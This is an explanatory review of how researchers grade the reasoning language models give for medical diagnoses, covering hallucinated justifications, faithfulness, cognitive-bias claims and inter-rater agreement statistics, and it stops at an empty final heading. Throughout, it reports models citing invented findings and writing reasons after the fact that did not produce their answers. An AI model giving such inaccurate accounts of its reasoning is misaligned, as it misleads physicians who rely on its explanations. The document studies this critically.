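# Grading the Reasoning Behind Language-Model Diagnoses

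## What is graded: the diagnosis, its reasons and the agreement between graders

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, after training on a very large body of writing. Given a written account of a patient, it can produce a diagnosis and usually gives reasons for it. The diagnosis is easy to grade because a test case has a known answer, which the model's answer either matches or does not. The reasons are harder to grade. If a model writes "acute appendicitis, because the patient has a fever", a physician has to check whether the patient had a fever and whether a fever suggests appendicitis. The physician cannot tell from the sentence whether the fever influenced the model's answer.

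The reasons matter most when nobody knows the correct diagnosis yet, which is the normal situation in medicine. A physician deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis can check the reasons before anyone can check the diagnosis.

### The parts of a diagnostic answer

The rest of this section uses an invented case. A 24-year-old man goes to a walk-in clinic with pain around the navel, nausea and vomiting. The physician presses on his abdomen, finds no tenderness, writes down "probable gastroenteritis" (an infection of the stomach and bowel) and tells him to come back if the pain moves or gets worse. The next day he is in an emergency department with worse pain, now in the lower right of the abdomen. Pressing there hurts, most of all at McBurney's point, about a third of the way from the right hip bone to the navel. Letting go also hurts, a sign called rebound tenderness. Nobody takes his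 temperature. Surgeons later remove an inflamed appendix.

The case is easy on purpose. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, give almost exactly these findings as the textbook picture of acute appendicitis. A model that receives the notes from both visits, but not the surgeons' report, might produce an answer with these parts:

| Part of the answer | Example | What a grader checks it against |
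|---|---|---|
| Findings cited | Pain in the lower right abdomen, vomiting, rebound tenderness | The patient's record |
| Medical facts recalled | Tenderness at McBurney's point is typical of appendicitis | Medical knowledge |
| Inferences | The pain has moved to one tender spot, so an inflamed appendix explains it better than gastroenteritis | The step from findings and facts to conclusion |
| Differential diagnosis | Appendicitis, gastroenteritis, kidney stone | The conditions that could explain the findings, ranked by likelihood |
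| Final diagnosis | Acute appendicitis | The known answer |

Findings, facts and inferences together make up the justification, whether the model produces them before or after the final diagnosis.

*ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same division. For each of its 7,031 questions about medical images, the model must state what it sees, what medical knowledge it recalls and how it combines the two. In one example the right answer is "fat", and an error at any of the three stages can lead a model to answer "abscess". An automated judge (a language model that grades another model's output) compared each stage with reference reasoning. Before the judge graded a later stage, the researchers replaced the earlier stages with correct versions, so that one early mistake did not count several times.

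The most accurate of the 11 models, Gemini-3-Flash, answered 80.1% of the questions correctly. The judge found errors in how the model read the image in 25.8% of the questions, in the knowledge it recalled in 4.0%, and in how it combined the two in 2.3%. Only 19.9% of the answers were wrong, so the model must have misread the image but still answered correctly on at least 5.9% of the questions. These rates should be treated with some caution because a language model wrote the reference reasoning, a second model from the same family did the judging, and the filter for bad references checked only their format and whether they fitted the right answer. The balance between the three sources of error may well be different in text-only cases, where the findings are already in words.

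### Four kinds of hallucinated justification

A hallucinated justification is a stated reason that the case does not support or that is medically false, whether or not the final diagnosis is correct. All four examples below reach the correct diagnosis, acute appendicitis, so a grader who looked only at the diagnosis would give each of them full marks.

Suppose the output contains the sentence "his temperature of 38.9 °C points to an inflamed organ", but the record doesn't include a temperature. The number is plausible and could even be correct, but the model had no access to it. A plausible finding still counts as unsupported if it isn't documented. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) includes this rule in its scoring scheme.

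Comparing the reasoning with the patient's record won't reveal a false medical fact, so graders need to check medical facts separately. For example, "Gastroenteritis does not cause vomiting, so his vomiting argues for the appendix" cites a real finding, but the reasoning is wrong because gastroenteritis does cause vomiting.

An inference can also fail when all its premises are true, as in "Appendicitis causes vomiting and he has vomited, which rules out gastroenteritis." The conclusion does not follow, because gastroenteritis also causes vomiting.

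The last item is the claimed cognitive bias, a statement that a named error of thinking affected a diagnosis. One example is "The clinic physician missed the appendicitis through anchoring: he fixed on gastroenteritis and ignored the tenderness in the lower right abdomen." But the physician had checked for this tenderness at the clinic and found none, and he had told the patient when to come back. The record can only support such a claim indirectly, because the claim is about what someone else was thinking.

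The line between an unsupported reason and a legitimate inference is less clear than these examples suggest, and a hallucination rate depends heavily on where graders draw it. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) tested this on medical notes that a model had written from conversations between physicians and patients. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% under a rule that counted every claim missing from the conversation, and 9.1% under a rule that accepted paraphrases and sound clinical inferences. One disputed claim was a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease caused by painkillers. The physician had never named the disease, but the patient's drugs, symptoms and family history pointed to it. Human annotators found a mean rate of 10.4%, close to the lenient rule's, but they may not have objected to the same claims as the automated check. Most of the hallucinations that remained under the lenient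 rule were invented medical history and unsupported entries about medication, which are absent findings in the sense used here.

Leaving out a finding such as the rebound tenderness weakens a justification, but it is a separate fault from hallucination. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into hallucination, omission and incompleteness.

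### Whether the reasons are true, support the diagnosis and produced it

Graders who call a justification "good" may mean that its reasons are true, that they support the diagnosis, or that they led the model to it. A justification can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

"He has vomited" is true but barely supports appendicitis over gastroenteritis, since both cause vomiting. "The scan shows a swollen appendix" would support appendicitis better than anything in the record, but nobody did a scan. Support also comes in degrees, and few diagnoses follow from the findings with certainty, so the fair standard is whether a competent physician could defend the step on the evidence available at that point.

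Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Suppose the model justifies a diagnosis of appendicitis by citing the rebound tenderness, which is in the record and does point to the appendix. The answer might still have come from the words "McBurney's point", which rarely appear in medical writing except near the word "appendicitis", or from a remark by the user that it looked like appendicitis. The rebound tenderness would then have played no part in the answer, but the written justification would be the same. Wu and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that step-by-step explanations can be plausible without reflecting how a model actually reached its decision.

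Reasons written before an answer may not have produced it. Wu and colleagues ran 95 models, none newer than 2025, on 87 tasks with real clinical text, asking once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning. When asked for reasoning, 82 of the 95 models scored lower, so the request did change their answers. This result doesn't show which of the stated reasons, if any, made the difference. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by deleting a mention of rebound tenderness from the case and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

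A faithful reason can also be false. If a model's answer depended on the false claim that gastroenteritis never causes vomiting, a justification that includes this claim is faithful. It is also useful, because a physician can catch the mistake. True reasons that support the answer but played no part in producing it are worse for the reader. A physician with a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or levels, can score whether the reasons are true and support the answer, but can't score faithfulness just by reading them.

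### Cognitive biases and what a record can show of them

Amoretti and Lalumera give the usual definition of a cognitive bias as a mental process that departs systematically from the optimal reasoning defined by logic and statistics, and so harms judgement. The medical literature names more than a hundred such biases, and four recur in the studies of model-written explanations. The definitions in the table follow Amoretti and Lalumera, and the right-hand column gives the sort of evidence the clinic's notes in the invented case would need to contain.

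| Bias | Definition | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Relying too heavily on the first information and failing to adjust when more arrives | The physician found tenderness in the lower right abdomen and left the diagnosis as it was |
| Confirmation bias | Seeking or favouring evidence for the diagnosis already in mind and playing down evidence against it | He asked about spoiled food and sick relatives, and passed over an answer that did not fit |
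| Availability bias | Judging a disease likely or unlikely by how easily examples come to mind | He gave the week's run of gastroenteritis patients as his grounds |
| Premature closure | Accepting a diagnosis before verifying it fully | He did not examine the abdomen and made no plan in case he was wrong |

The biases in these rows overlap in practice. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (2017), a pilot study with simulated emergencies, found that anchoring was associated with premature closure and with delay in reaching the right diagnosis. It describes how one bias leads to another when a physician fixes on an early impression, then either stops looking or looks only for evidence that fits it. Two graders can agree on every event in that sequence and still record different biases.

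A deeper problem with the definition is that biases are supposed to work below awareness, whereas a medical record contains what a physician asked, found, did and chose to write down. And a mental shortcut is not always an error. Amoretti and Lalumera give the example of an emergency physician who recognises appendicitis by its likeness to the textbook picture. This shortcut, representativeness, also appears on lists of biases, but in that setting it is fast and usually right. Anyone who attributes a wrong diagnosis to a cognitive bias is therefore claiming that the physician thought in a certain way, that it was a mistake to do so in that situation, and that the mistake led to the wrong diagnosis. In the invented case, gastroenteritis may have been the best reading of the first day's findings, so the wrong diagnosis need not have involved any bias.

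### Measuring agreement between graders

Researchers ask two or more people to judge the same explanations independently and measure how well the judgements match, because no operation or laboratory test can show whether anchoring took place.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which both graders give the same label. Its weakness is that graders will agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

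$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and negative values are worse than chance. Suppose two graders judge 100 explanations for the presence of a bias, with these results:

| | Grader B: present | Grader B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: present | 90 | 5 |
| Grader A: absent | 5 | 0 |

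The two graders agreed on 90 of 100 cases, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each chose "present" 95 times. Two people who used that label 95% of the time without regard to the explanations would both choose "present" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of cases and both choose "absent" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means the graders agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

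This strikes many people as absurd. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, discusses a nearly identical table, with 94.4% raw agreement and a negative score on a close relative of kappa, and he takes the result as proof that such measures estimate chance badly. On his account, agreement by chance happens only when at least one grader is guessing, as if by tossing a coin, and graders guess on only some of the items. He cannot observe which items those are, so he estimates their share from the labels. An even split between "present" and "absent" suggests a lot of guessing, and a lopsided split suggests little. If π is the average share of "present" labels, his estimate of guessing is 4π(1 − π), and half of the guesses produce agreement:

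$$\text{chance agreement} = 2\pi(1-\pi) = 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

Putting that number into the same formula gives Gwet's AC1: (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89. The same table therefore gives −0.05 or 0.89, depending only on whether chance agreement is estimated as 0.905 or 0.095. If the ratings had been evenly split, with the graders agreeing on "present" 45 times and on "absent" 45 times and disagreeing five times in each direction, chance agreement would be 0.5 by either method and both measures would be 0.80.

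Gwet is right that kappa can fall even when graders are equally skilled. If two graders are each right 95% of the time, independently of each other and whether or not the bias is present, they agree on 90.5% of items however common the bias is. But his formula for kappa gives 0.81 when half of the explanations contain the bias, 0.45 when 95% do and 0.14 when 99% do. Kappa falls because the sample has hardly any explanations without the bias on which the graders could show their skill.

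Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that AC1 is worse than the problem it was meant to fix. They note that 2π(1 − π) is also the rate at which two independent graders would *disagree*, which is an odd thing to subtract from observed agreement. They also show that AC1 can be high when agreement is at its minimum. In their example, two graders each choose "positive" 90% of the time and agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, yet AC1 is 0.76. The same is true of the 100 explanations above, where each grader chose "absent" five times but never for the same explanation. Two graders who ignored the explanations and wrote "present" at random 95% of the time would be expected to reach an AC1 of about 0.90, slightly higher than that of the pair who graded those 100 explanations.

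The dispute is about how to interpret a long run of "present" labels. Gwet's model assumes that a grader who isn't guessing is right, so it doesn't account for one who wrongly ticks "bias present" out of habit, on the assumption that any misdiagnosis must involve some bias. AC1 overstates the graders' reliability when such habits are likely, while kappa understates it when the bias really is present in nearly every case. The table of counts is more informative than either statistic. It shows that 95% of the "present" labels had a match from the other grader, but none of the "absent" labels did. Two graders with the 95% accuracy imagined earlier would have agreed on "absent" about five times in a sample like this one.

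The choice of measure also affects the words used to describe agreement. Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (2020) notes that Landis and Koch admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, applied both measures to psychiatrists' ratings of schizoid personality disorder. For one pair of raters, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757, so agreement on the same ratings was "moderate" by kappa but "substantial" by AC1. Vach and Gerke object to using the scale, which was made for kappa, to interpret AC1. They are right, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa and the scale therefore makes agreement sound better.

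Even when graders really agree, they can be wrong. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians and three automated judges checked model-written descriptions of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers measured agreement with AC1 because several items were present in at least 85% of the descriptions. Unlike graders of a claimed bias, they knew what each description was supposed to contain, so they could compare the judgements with the intended content as well as with each other. The automated judges mostly agreed with one another regardless of what the text contained.

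## How a diagnosis can be right while its reasons are wrong

A bad argument can lead to the same diagnosis as a good one. For the invented patient, the 24-year-old man whose pain moved from his navel to the lower right of his abdomen, a language model could reach "acute appendicitis" in at least five ways despite false or irrelevant reasons. Some of these are possible only because of how researchers build tests. Others could happen in any clinic, and a single answer can combine several.

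### Five routes to the right answer

Many medical tests are multiple-choice, which lets a model find the answer by ruling out the alternatives. Suppose the options for the young man are appendicitis, gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy, a twisted ovary and a ruptured ovarian cyst. His sex rules out three of the five, so a guess between the other two would be right half the time. If the model then rules out gastroenteritis on the false ground that it doesn't cause vomiting, it reaches the right answer without making a single correct statement about the appendix.

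Question writers can make elimination harder. In *Evaluating Hallucination and Diagnostic Reliability of LLMs*, Hazra, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) gave four models 30 image-based cases, each with three wrong options designed to exploit visual similarity, confusion about anatomy, and plausible-sounding wording. The models' explanations still differed greatly from the imaging features that clinicians would expect, even when the models chose the correct option.

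The type of question also matters. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compared models with physicians on a prenatal diagnosis exam. ChatGPT-5 and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 got every matching question right. On questions about a described patient, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. Being able to eliminate options on matching questions may explain part of the difference between the two question types, but matching questions also require less reasoning.

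A model can also recall the answer if its training text included the case. For example, a journal might have published the young man's story before test writers shortened it. A model trained on the journal could recognise the case from his age and the path of the pain, and answer "appendicitis" without weighing the findings. It might also cite a temperature of 38.9 °C that the journal printed but the test writers cut. The diagnosis would be correct, but the fever would look invented to a grader.

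Researchers can seldom rule out recall when their cases are public. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, acknowledge this possibility for the 29 cases they used, and it also applies to benchmarks that draw on published case reports, such as MedCaseReasoning. Similarly, in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), researchers gave models reference material for each question, and some answers were correct although the model had disregarded the material. Those answers probably came from training.

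The third route can occur even when the test has no flaw. The young man has tenderness in the lower right abdomen, rebound tenderness and pain that has moved, and any one of these might be enough to put appendicitis ahead of gastroenteritis. If the model also cites a fever it invented, its answer is the same as it would have been without the fever. Of the five routes, this is the least risky for a physician who relies on the explanation, because the true findings still make a good argument for the diagnosis.

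Questions with images often include enough text to answer them without the image. *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* tested GPT-4V, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. The model answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone, and adding the images did not improve its score. On those 76 questions, it could have misdescribed the image completely and still answered correctly. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* cites an evaluation by Huppertz and colleagues in which accuracy rose from 8.3% with images alone to 29.1% when the prompt supplied context. The model also often fabricated findings in that evaluation.

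Two errors can also cancel. Suppose the model misreads the emergency department's note and wrongly records that releasing pressure on the abdomen did not hurt. Suppose it also wrongly treats the absence of this rebound tenderness as typical of appendicitis. Together, the two mistakes support a diagnosis of appendicitis, just as the true finding and the true fact would. If a physician corrected only one of them, the argument would count against the right diagnosis. Cancelling errors are probably rare because the two mistakes have to match, and a procedure that corrects each stage before grading the next, as in ClinHallu, keeps them from cancelling.

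Finally, the model may settle on the answer and then write reasons to fit it. When asked why the young man has appendicitis, a model can list the textbook features: pain that moves, loss of appetite, fever, and a raised white cell count. Only the moving pain is in his record. Reasons written this way can also be entirely true if the patient happens to match the textbook.

### Flawed reasons behind GPT-4V's correct answers

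*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that correct diagnoses often come with faulty reasoning. The researchers tested GPT-4V on 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz that pairs one or more medical pictures with a short question and five options. GPT-4V had to describe the image, recall medical knowledge and reason step by step to an answer, each under its own heading. It answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. Nine physicians, each answering questions in their own specialty without looking anything up, scored 77.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the internet and other references, they scored 95.2%.

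The same physicians then read GPT-4V's explanations with the journal's official answer and explanation beside them. They graded each of the three parts as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Of the correct answers, 35.5% had explanations with a flaw in at least one part. The table gives the figures from the paper's journal version, which differ from those in an early preprint. The counts were calculated from the percentages, and the kappas come from a second set of physicians who regraded 34 internal medicine questions.

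| Part of the explanation | Correct answers with a flaw in this part | Number out of 169 | Kappa between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reading | 27.2% | 46 | 0.470 |
| Recall of medical knowledge | 8.9% | 15 | 0.562 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% | 21 | 0.698 |
| At least one of the three | 35.5% | 60 | not reported |

The first three counts add up to 82, so some of the 60 answers had flaws in more than one part. The image row matters less for text-only diagnosis. Flaws in recall or reasoning affected between 21 and 36 of the correct answers (12% to 21%). That range is a better guide than 35.5% to what the same model might have done with written findings.

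The flaws vary a lot in seriousness. On one question, GPT-4V counted three CT images where there were two. On another, it didn't recognise that two pictures of skin lesions, taken from different angles, showed the same disease, but it had enough other evidence to identify malignant syphilis. On a third, it answered correctly but gave no sound reason for excluding Argyll Robertson pupil, an eye sign that looks much like the correct answer but has a very different cause. This flaw is the most worrying of the three, because the explanation wouldn't help a physician who met Argyll Robertson pupil in practice.

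The 35.5% figure could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the "partially correct" grade covered minor omissions and must account for much of the total. For the reasoning part, the definition of "incorrect" included "leading to an incorrect conclusion", so physicians who followed the guideline exactly could never give that grade to reasoning that ended in the right answer. The physicians also agreed least on image reading, where they found most of the flaws. The figure could be too low if weaker graders missed some flaws. Physicians who answered more questions correctly themselves also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.917 across the nine specialties. But each specialty had only one physician, so the grader's skill can't be separated from the specialty's difficulty.

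GPT-4V is now an old model, but two years later image reading was still by far the largest source of error for Gemini-3-Flash in ClinHallu. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the ClinHallu rates cover wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Text-only cases and reasons written to order

*Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on written records, so misread pictures can't explain its results. The records came from a form covering joint pain, stiffness, fever, rashes and earlier illnesses, and described 160 patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India. Models had to decide whether each patient had rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. The abstract reports that the best model was right about 95% of the time and that specialists judged nearly 68% of the reasoning incorrect.

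Because 85% of the patients in the collection had rheumatoid arthritis, a program that always gave that diagnosis would be right 85% of the time. The specialists graded explanations for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. They graded GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in four set-ups: working alone, with access to earlier patients' records, with that access plus two rounds of review, and with that access plus three rounds. Working alone, Gemini 2.0 Flash got nine of the ten diagnoses right, but the specialists judged only one of its ten explanations correct, so at least eight of its correct diagnoses came with flawed explanations. GPT-4o got nine or ten diagnoses right in every set-up, and two to four explanations right.

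Across these eight combinations, the specialists accepted 30% of the explanations without reservation. The remaining 70% is close to the published 68%, which suggests that "incorrect" in the abstract includes explanations with only minor flaws. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, 40% to 60% of the explanations had major flaws, depending on the set-up. That share is still high, but with ten patients, each explanation changes it by ten percentage points.

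The study is useful because of how it obtained the reasons. The published prompts for diagnosis told the model to give only the diagnosis. A separate prompt contained the patient's answers and the diagnosis, then asked for reasons, with a list of twelve factors to consider. The explanations that the specialists graded therefore appear to have been written to support a diagnosis already made. They may have had little to do with how the models chose "rheumatoid arthritis". Some records offered a much easier way to choose it, such as that of a 45-year-old woman, which listed rheumatoid arthritis as a previous diagnosis.

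Her case shows that a model can count the same symptom for or against the same diagnosis. Her pain grew worse with activity and eased with rest. The clinicians' list of factors gave the opposite pattern, pain that worsens after rest and improves with activity, as a mark of rheumatoid arthritis. GPT-4o listed her relief with rest as a point in favour of the disease when it did not have the earlier patients' records, and as a point against it when it did. It diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis both times, but at most one of its explanations can have been right about what her relief with rest meant.

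Gemini 2.0 Flash had to explain why another patient, aged 39, did not have rheumatoid arthritis. Its first reason was that the earlier patients in its reference records were 49. It also cited other differences from those patients as evidence, including her difficulty sleeping. The specialists graded the flaw in this explanation as minor. A stricter grader could easily have called it major, since a difference from a handful of other patients is almost no evidence of whether someone has the disease.

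### Failed differentials before correct final diagnoses

Rao and colleagues checked the steps that come before a final diagnosis. They gave 21 models 29 cases from the professional edition of the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in stages, with questions on the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. For each question, the model had to select all the options that applied from a list. Medical students compared its answer with the manual's key and gave full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one.

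By this standard, the models' failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. HealthDay (2026), a medical news service, reports that every model's failure rate was above 80% there and under 40% for the final diagnosis. Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a republished press release, reports that more than 90% of final diagnoses were correct once the models had all the information, presumably by a more lenient count. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so newer models, or the same ones with more time to reason, may well do better.

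The all-or-nothing rule accounts for part of the gap. Imagine a differential diagnosis question with ten options, and a model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right with a probability of

$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

and so fails 80% of such questions while being right about most of what it was asked. The models' overall accuracy in the study was in fact between 81% and 90%. In a regression on question-level accuracy, final diagnosis came out only about 21 percentage points ahead of differential diagnosis, roughly half the gap that the failure rates suggest. A 21-point difference is still substantial. The models were clearly worse at saying which diseases deserved consideration than at naming the disease at the end.

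This result can't show that the models reached right diagnoses for wrong reasons, because nobody graded their reasons. Suppose the answer key for the young man's first visit lists gastroenteritis, appendicitis and kidney stone, and a model fails the question because it leaves out kidney stone. The next stage supplies the tenderness and rebound tenderness found a day later, and the model answers "appendicitis, because of the tenderness at McBurney's point". The model did poorly on the intermediate step, but its final diagnosis is right and the reason it gave is true.

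As Technology Networks notes, the models received the next batch of findings even if they had failed the differential diagnosis. A physician who forgets a disease at the start may never order the test that would reveal it, but the models in this study received the test result anyway. A good final diagnosis therefore didn't depend on a good differential. That is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use these models early in a patient's illness, even if every justification they write is true.

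Rao and colleagues go further and argue that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", which is close to saying that they show premature closure. The failure rates alone don't support this, because a model also failed if it selected all the right diseases and one extra, which means it kept too many possibilities open. Telling these two failings apart would require separate counts of missing and extra options.

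### An inpatient study that found no large gaps

The best evidence that good diagnoses tend to come with good reasoning is in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested ten models on patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg, including scans, laboratory results and physicians' notes. For 300 of the patients, panels of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis and recorded their reasoning. Three language models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several scales, including diagnosis and clinical reasoning, and the researchers averaged the three scores on each scale.

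The two scores rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that they put all the answers in the same order. They never differed by three points or more in 3,033 pairs of a case and a model. (This count is puzzling, because ten models and 300 patients make at most 3,000 pairs, and the answers reported for each model add up to 2,734.) Bassett and colleagues conclude that the result "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

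Some of the models' success deserves credit. The patients left hospital between March and October 2025, and their records were not public teaching cases, so the models probably didn't succeed by recalling published cases. They also had no answer options to eliminate. Their reasons were at least specific to the diagnosis. If the models had given the same vague explanation for every patient, their reasoning scores would have stayed roughly level while their diagnosis scores rose and fell, which didn't happen.

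The scoring could miss a correct diagnosis with false reasons. A model that picked the right disease by superficial resemblance and then wrote out the textbook reasons for it would score well on both diagnosis and reasoning. This is because the reasoning score measured how closely the model's causal explanation and key findings matched those of the specialist panel. A model that names the panel's disease will usually give a similar explanation, since explanations of appendicitis, for example, vary little. A model that names another disease can hardly match the panel's explanation, even if it argues carefully from the record. Much of the correlation between the two scores therefore follows from how the reasoning score is defined.

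The jury also never saw the patient's record. If a model justified appendicitis with an invented temperature of 38.9 °C, the jurors could not have known that nobody had taken the temperature. They might have noticed if the panel had written "no fever", but the panels' notes were short. Bassett and colleagues also describe the procedure inconsistently, stating at one point that the jury had no access to the panel's reasoning. If so, the jurors could judge only whether the reasons suited the diagnosis, which would link the two scores even more closely.

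A three-point gap is a very demanding test. On a scale from 1 to 5, the three jurors would have to average something like a 5 for the diagnosis and a 2 for the reasoning. If an explanation had four sound reasons and two invented ones, a juror who spotted both invented reasons might reasonably give it a 3, and the answer would still not count as a mismatch. Most of the flaws that Jin and colleagues found in explanations, such as the miscounted CT images, would have lowered the reasoning score by far less than three points.

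Another comparison also suggests that the reasoning score was partly a second diagnosis score. On the 300 answers that the specialist panels also scored, the jury's reasoning scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the panels' reasoning scores. That is lower than the 0.85 between the jury's own scores for reasoning and diagnosis. This pattern is consistent with jurors letting the diagnosis influence how they judged the reasoning, but it isn't decisive, because scores from the same graders tend to correlate for other reasons too.

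Even graders with the whole record can be generous when the diagnosis is right. In one published example, a panel gave 5 out of 5 to a model's reasoning about a patient with a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The specialists had written that the CT scan showed no bleeding, which distinguishes this kind of stroke from one caused by a haemorrhage. The model wrote only that the CT images "would help rule out haemorrhage", then gave the diagnosis without stating what the scan showed. By Jin and colleagues' standard, this reasoning skipped a step and should have been graded "partially correct".

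An accident in the same study showed that the models could make most of the diagnoses from the rest of the record when they couldn't read the radiology reports. The researchers first sent the reports at a resolution too low to read, although the scans themselves were fine. When they repeated the work with readable reports, none of the seven models they compared raised its average overall score by more than 0.37 points on the five-point scale, and Claude 4.1 Opus did not improve. A model that cited an unreadable report as support would have lost few points, because the jury could not check what the report contained or whether the model had been able to read it.

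## A study that graded claimed cognitive biases for hallucination

Some of the reasons a model gives concern the doctor rather than the patient, such as a claim that a cognitive bias caused a misdiagnosis. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024) graded such claims for hallucination and reported no hallucinations in any of its 16 cases. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, so its accuracy figures are out of date. The hallucination result is still worth examining closely, because a badly designed test could easily miss hallucinations that were there.

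### Sixteen misdiagnoses and four simulated doctors

The researchers searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for case reports that mention cognitive bias. They found 162, judged 37 eligible and chose 15. To be eligible, a report had to attribute the wrong diagnosis to a cognitive bias, and the right diagnosis could not be a rare disease. A sixteenth, unpublished case came from a critical care specialist's own experience.

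For each case, the researchers wrote up the information available before the first diagnosis. They left out what the physicians had diagnosed and everything that happened afterwards, and used written descriptions in place of X-rays and scans. GPT-4 Turbo then played four doctors, or agents, who discussed the case:

- Junior Resident I made the first diagnosis. Its prompt described a doctor who jumps to conclusions but accepts feedback. After the discussion it gave the most likely diagnosis and one alternative.
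- Junior Resident II looked for findings that did not fit the first diagnosis and suggested others.
- The Senior Doctor had instructions to "identify and name all the cognitive biases" of the junior doctors. It also had to propose two likely diagnoses, excluding the first one.
- The Recorder summarised the discussion under set headings, one of which was for lessons about cognitive biases.

The agents discussed each case five times from the beginning, which made 80 runs.

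Case 12 involved a 27-year-old woman with sudden, sharp pain on the left side of her chest that eased when she sat forward. Her D-dimer, a blood test that can point to a clot, was positive, and her chest X-ray report listed no acute findings. Her physicians diagnosed a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) and began treating it. She actually had a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), which whoever read the X-ray had missed.

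Junior Resident I also began with pulmonary embolism. Junior Resident II then had to argue against that diagnosis, and the Senior Doctor had to name the biases behind it. A remark such as "You anchored on the D-dimer" would have satisfied the Senior Doctor's instructions. After the discussion, Junior Resident I ranked pneumothorax first in three runs and second in the other two.

Anchoring probably doesn't explain the original mistake. An embolism was a sensible first guess given the patient's pain, a positive D-dimer and an apparently clear X-ray. The decisive error was misreading the X-ray. The agents never saw the image, so they could doubt the report but could not find what it omitted. Ke and colleagues nevertheless credit the agents with identifying a pneumothorax that clinicians had overlooked.

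The agents could also have reached the answer without any insight into bias. In *Breaking Bias*, the original report of this case, Brown, Nazeer and colleagues (2023) entered the woman's symptoms into Symptomate, a commercial symptom checker, which listed pulmonary embolism and pneumothorax as possible causes. The Senior Doctor's prompt excluded the first diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, which left only pneumothorax on that list.

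Telling the Senior Doctor to exclude the first diagnosis could only help in this study, because Junior Resident I's first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs. If it had been right, the Senior Doctor would still have had to argue for a different one.

### The penalty for inappropriate bias claims

Ke and colleagues call cognitive biases subjective and note that a single case may involve several, so they didn't require the agents to find any particular bias. They penalised only "inappropriate" discussion of biases, and would mark any scenario that contained it as inaccurate because of hallucination.

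This leniency makes sense because the common biases overlap, so a fixed answer key would penalize reasonable labels. But an agent also loses nothing for overlooking the bias blamed in the case report. The preprint doesn't define "inappropriate", identify who graded the bias claims or report how well the graders agreed. These gaps are serious because physicians often disagree about which biases are present.

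The results table lists "None" under hallucinated biases for all 16 cases. It also gives totals of 57 correct top diagnoses in 80 runs (71.3%) and 64 runs (80%) with the correct diagnosis among the final two. The total of 57 seems to be a mistake, because the figures for the individual cases add up to 52 (65%).

In three cases, the right diagnosis was never among the final two. These were tuberculosis first mistaken for heart failure, heart failure in a small child first mistaken for asthma, and poor blood supply to the bowel first mistaken for a womb infection. The agents discussed these cases 15 times in total, and the graders objected to none of the bias claims. The graders may have been right, since someone can explain why a diagnosis was hasty without knowing the correct one. They may also have accepted any familiar bias label whenever the first diagnosis was wrong.

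### What changed in the journal version

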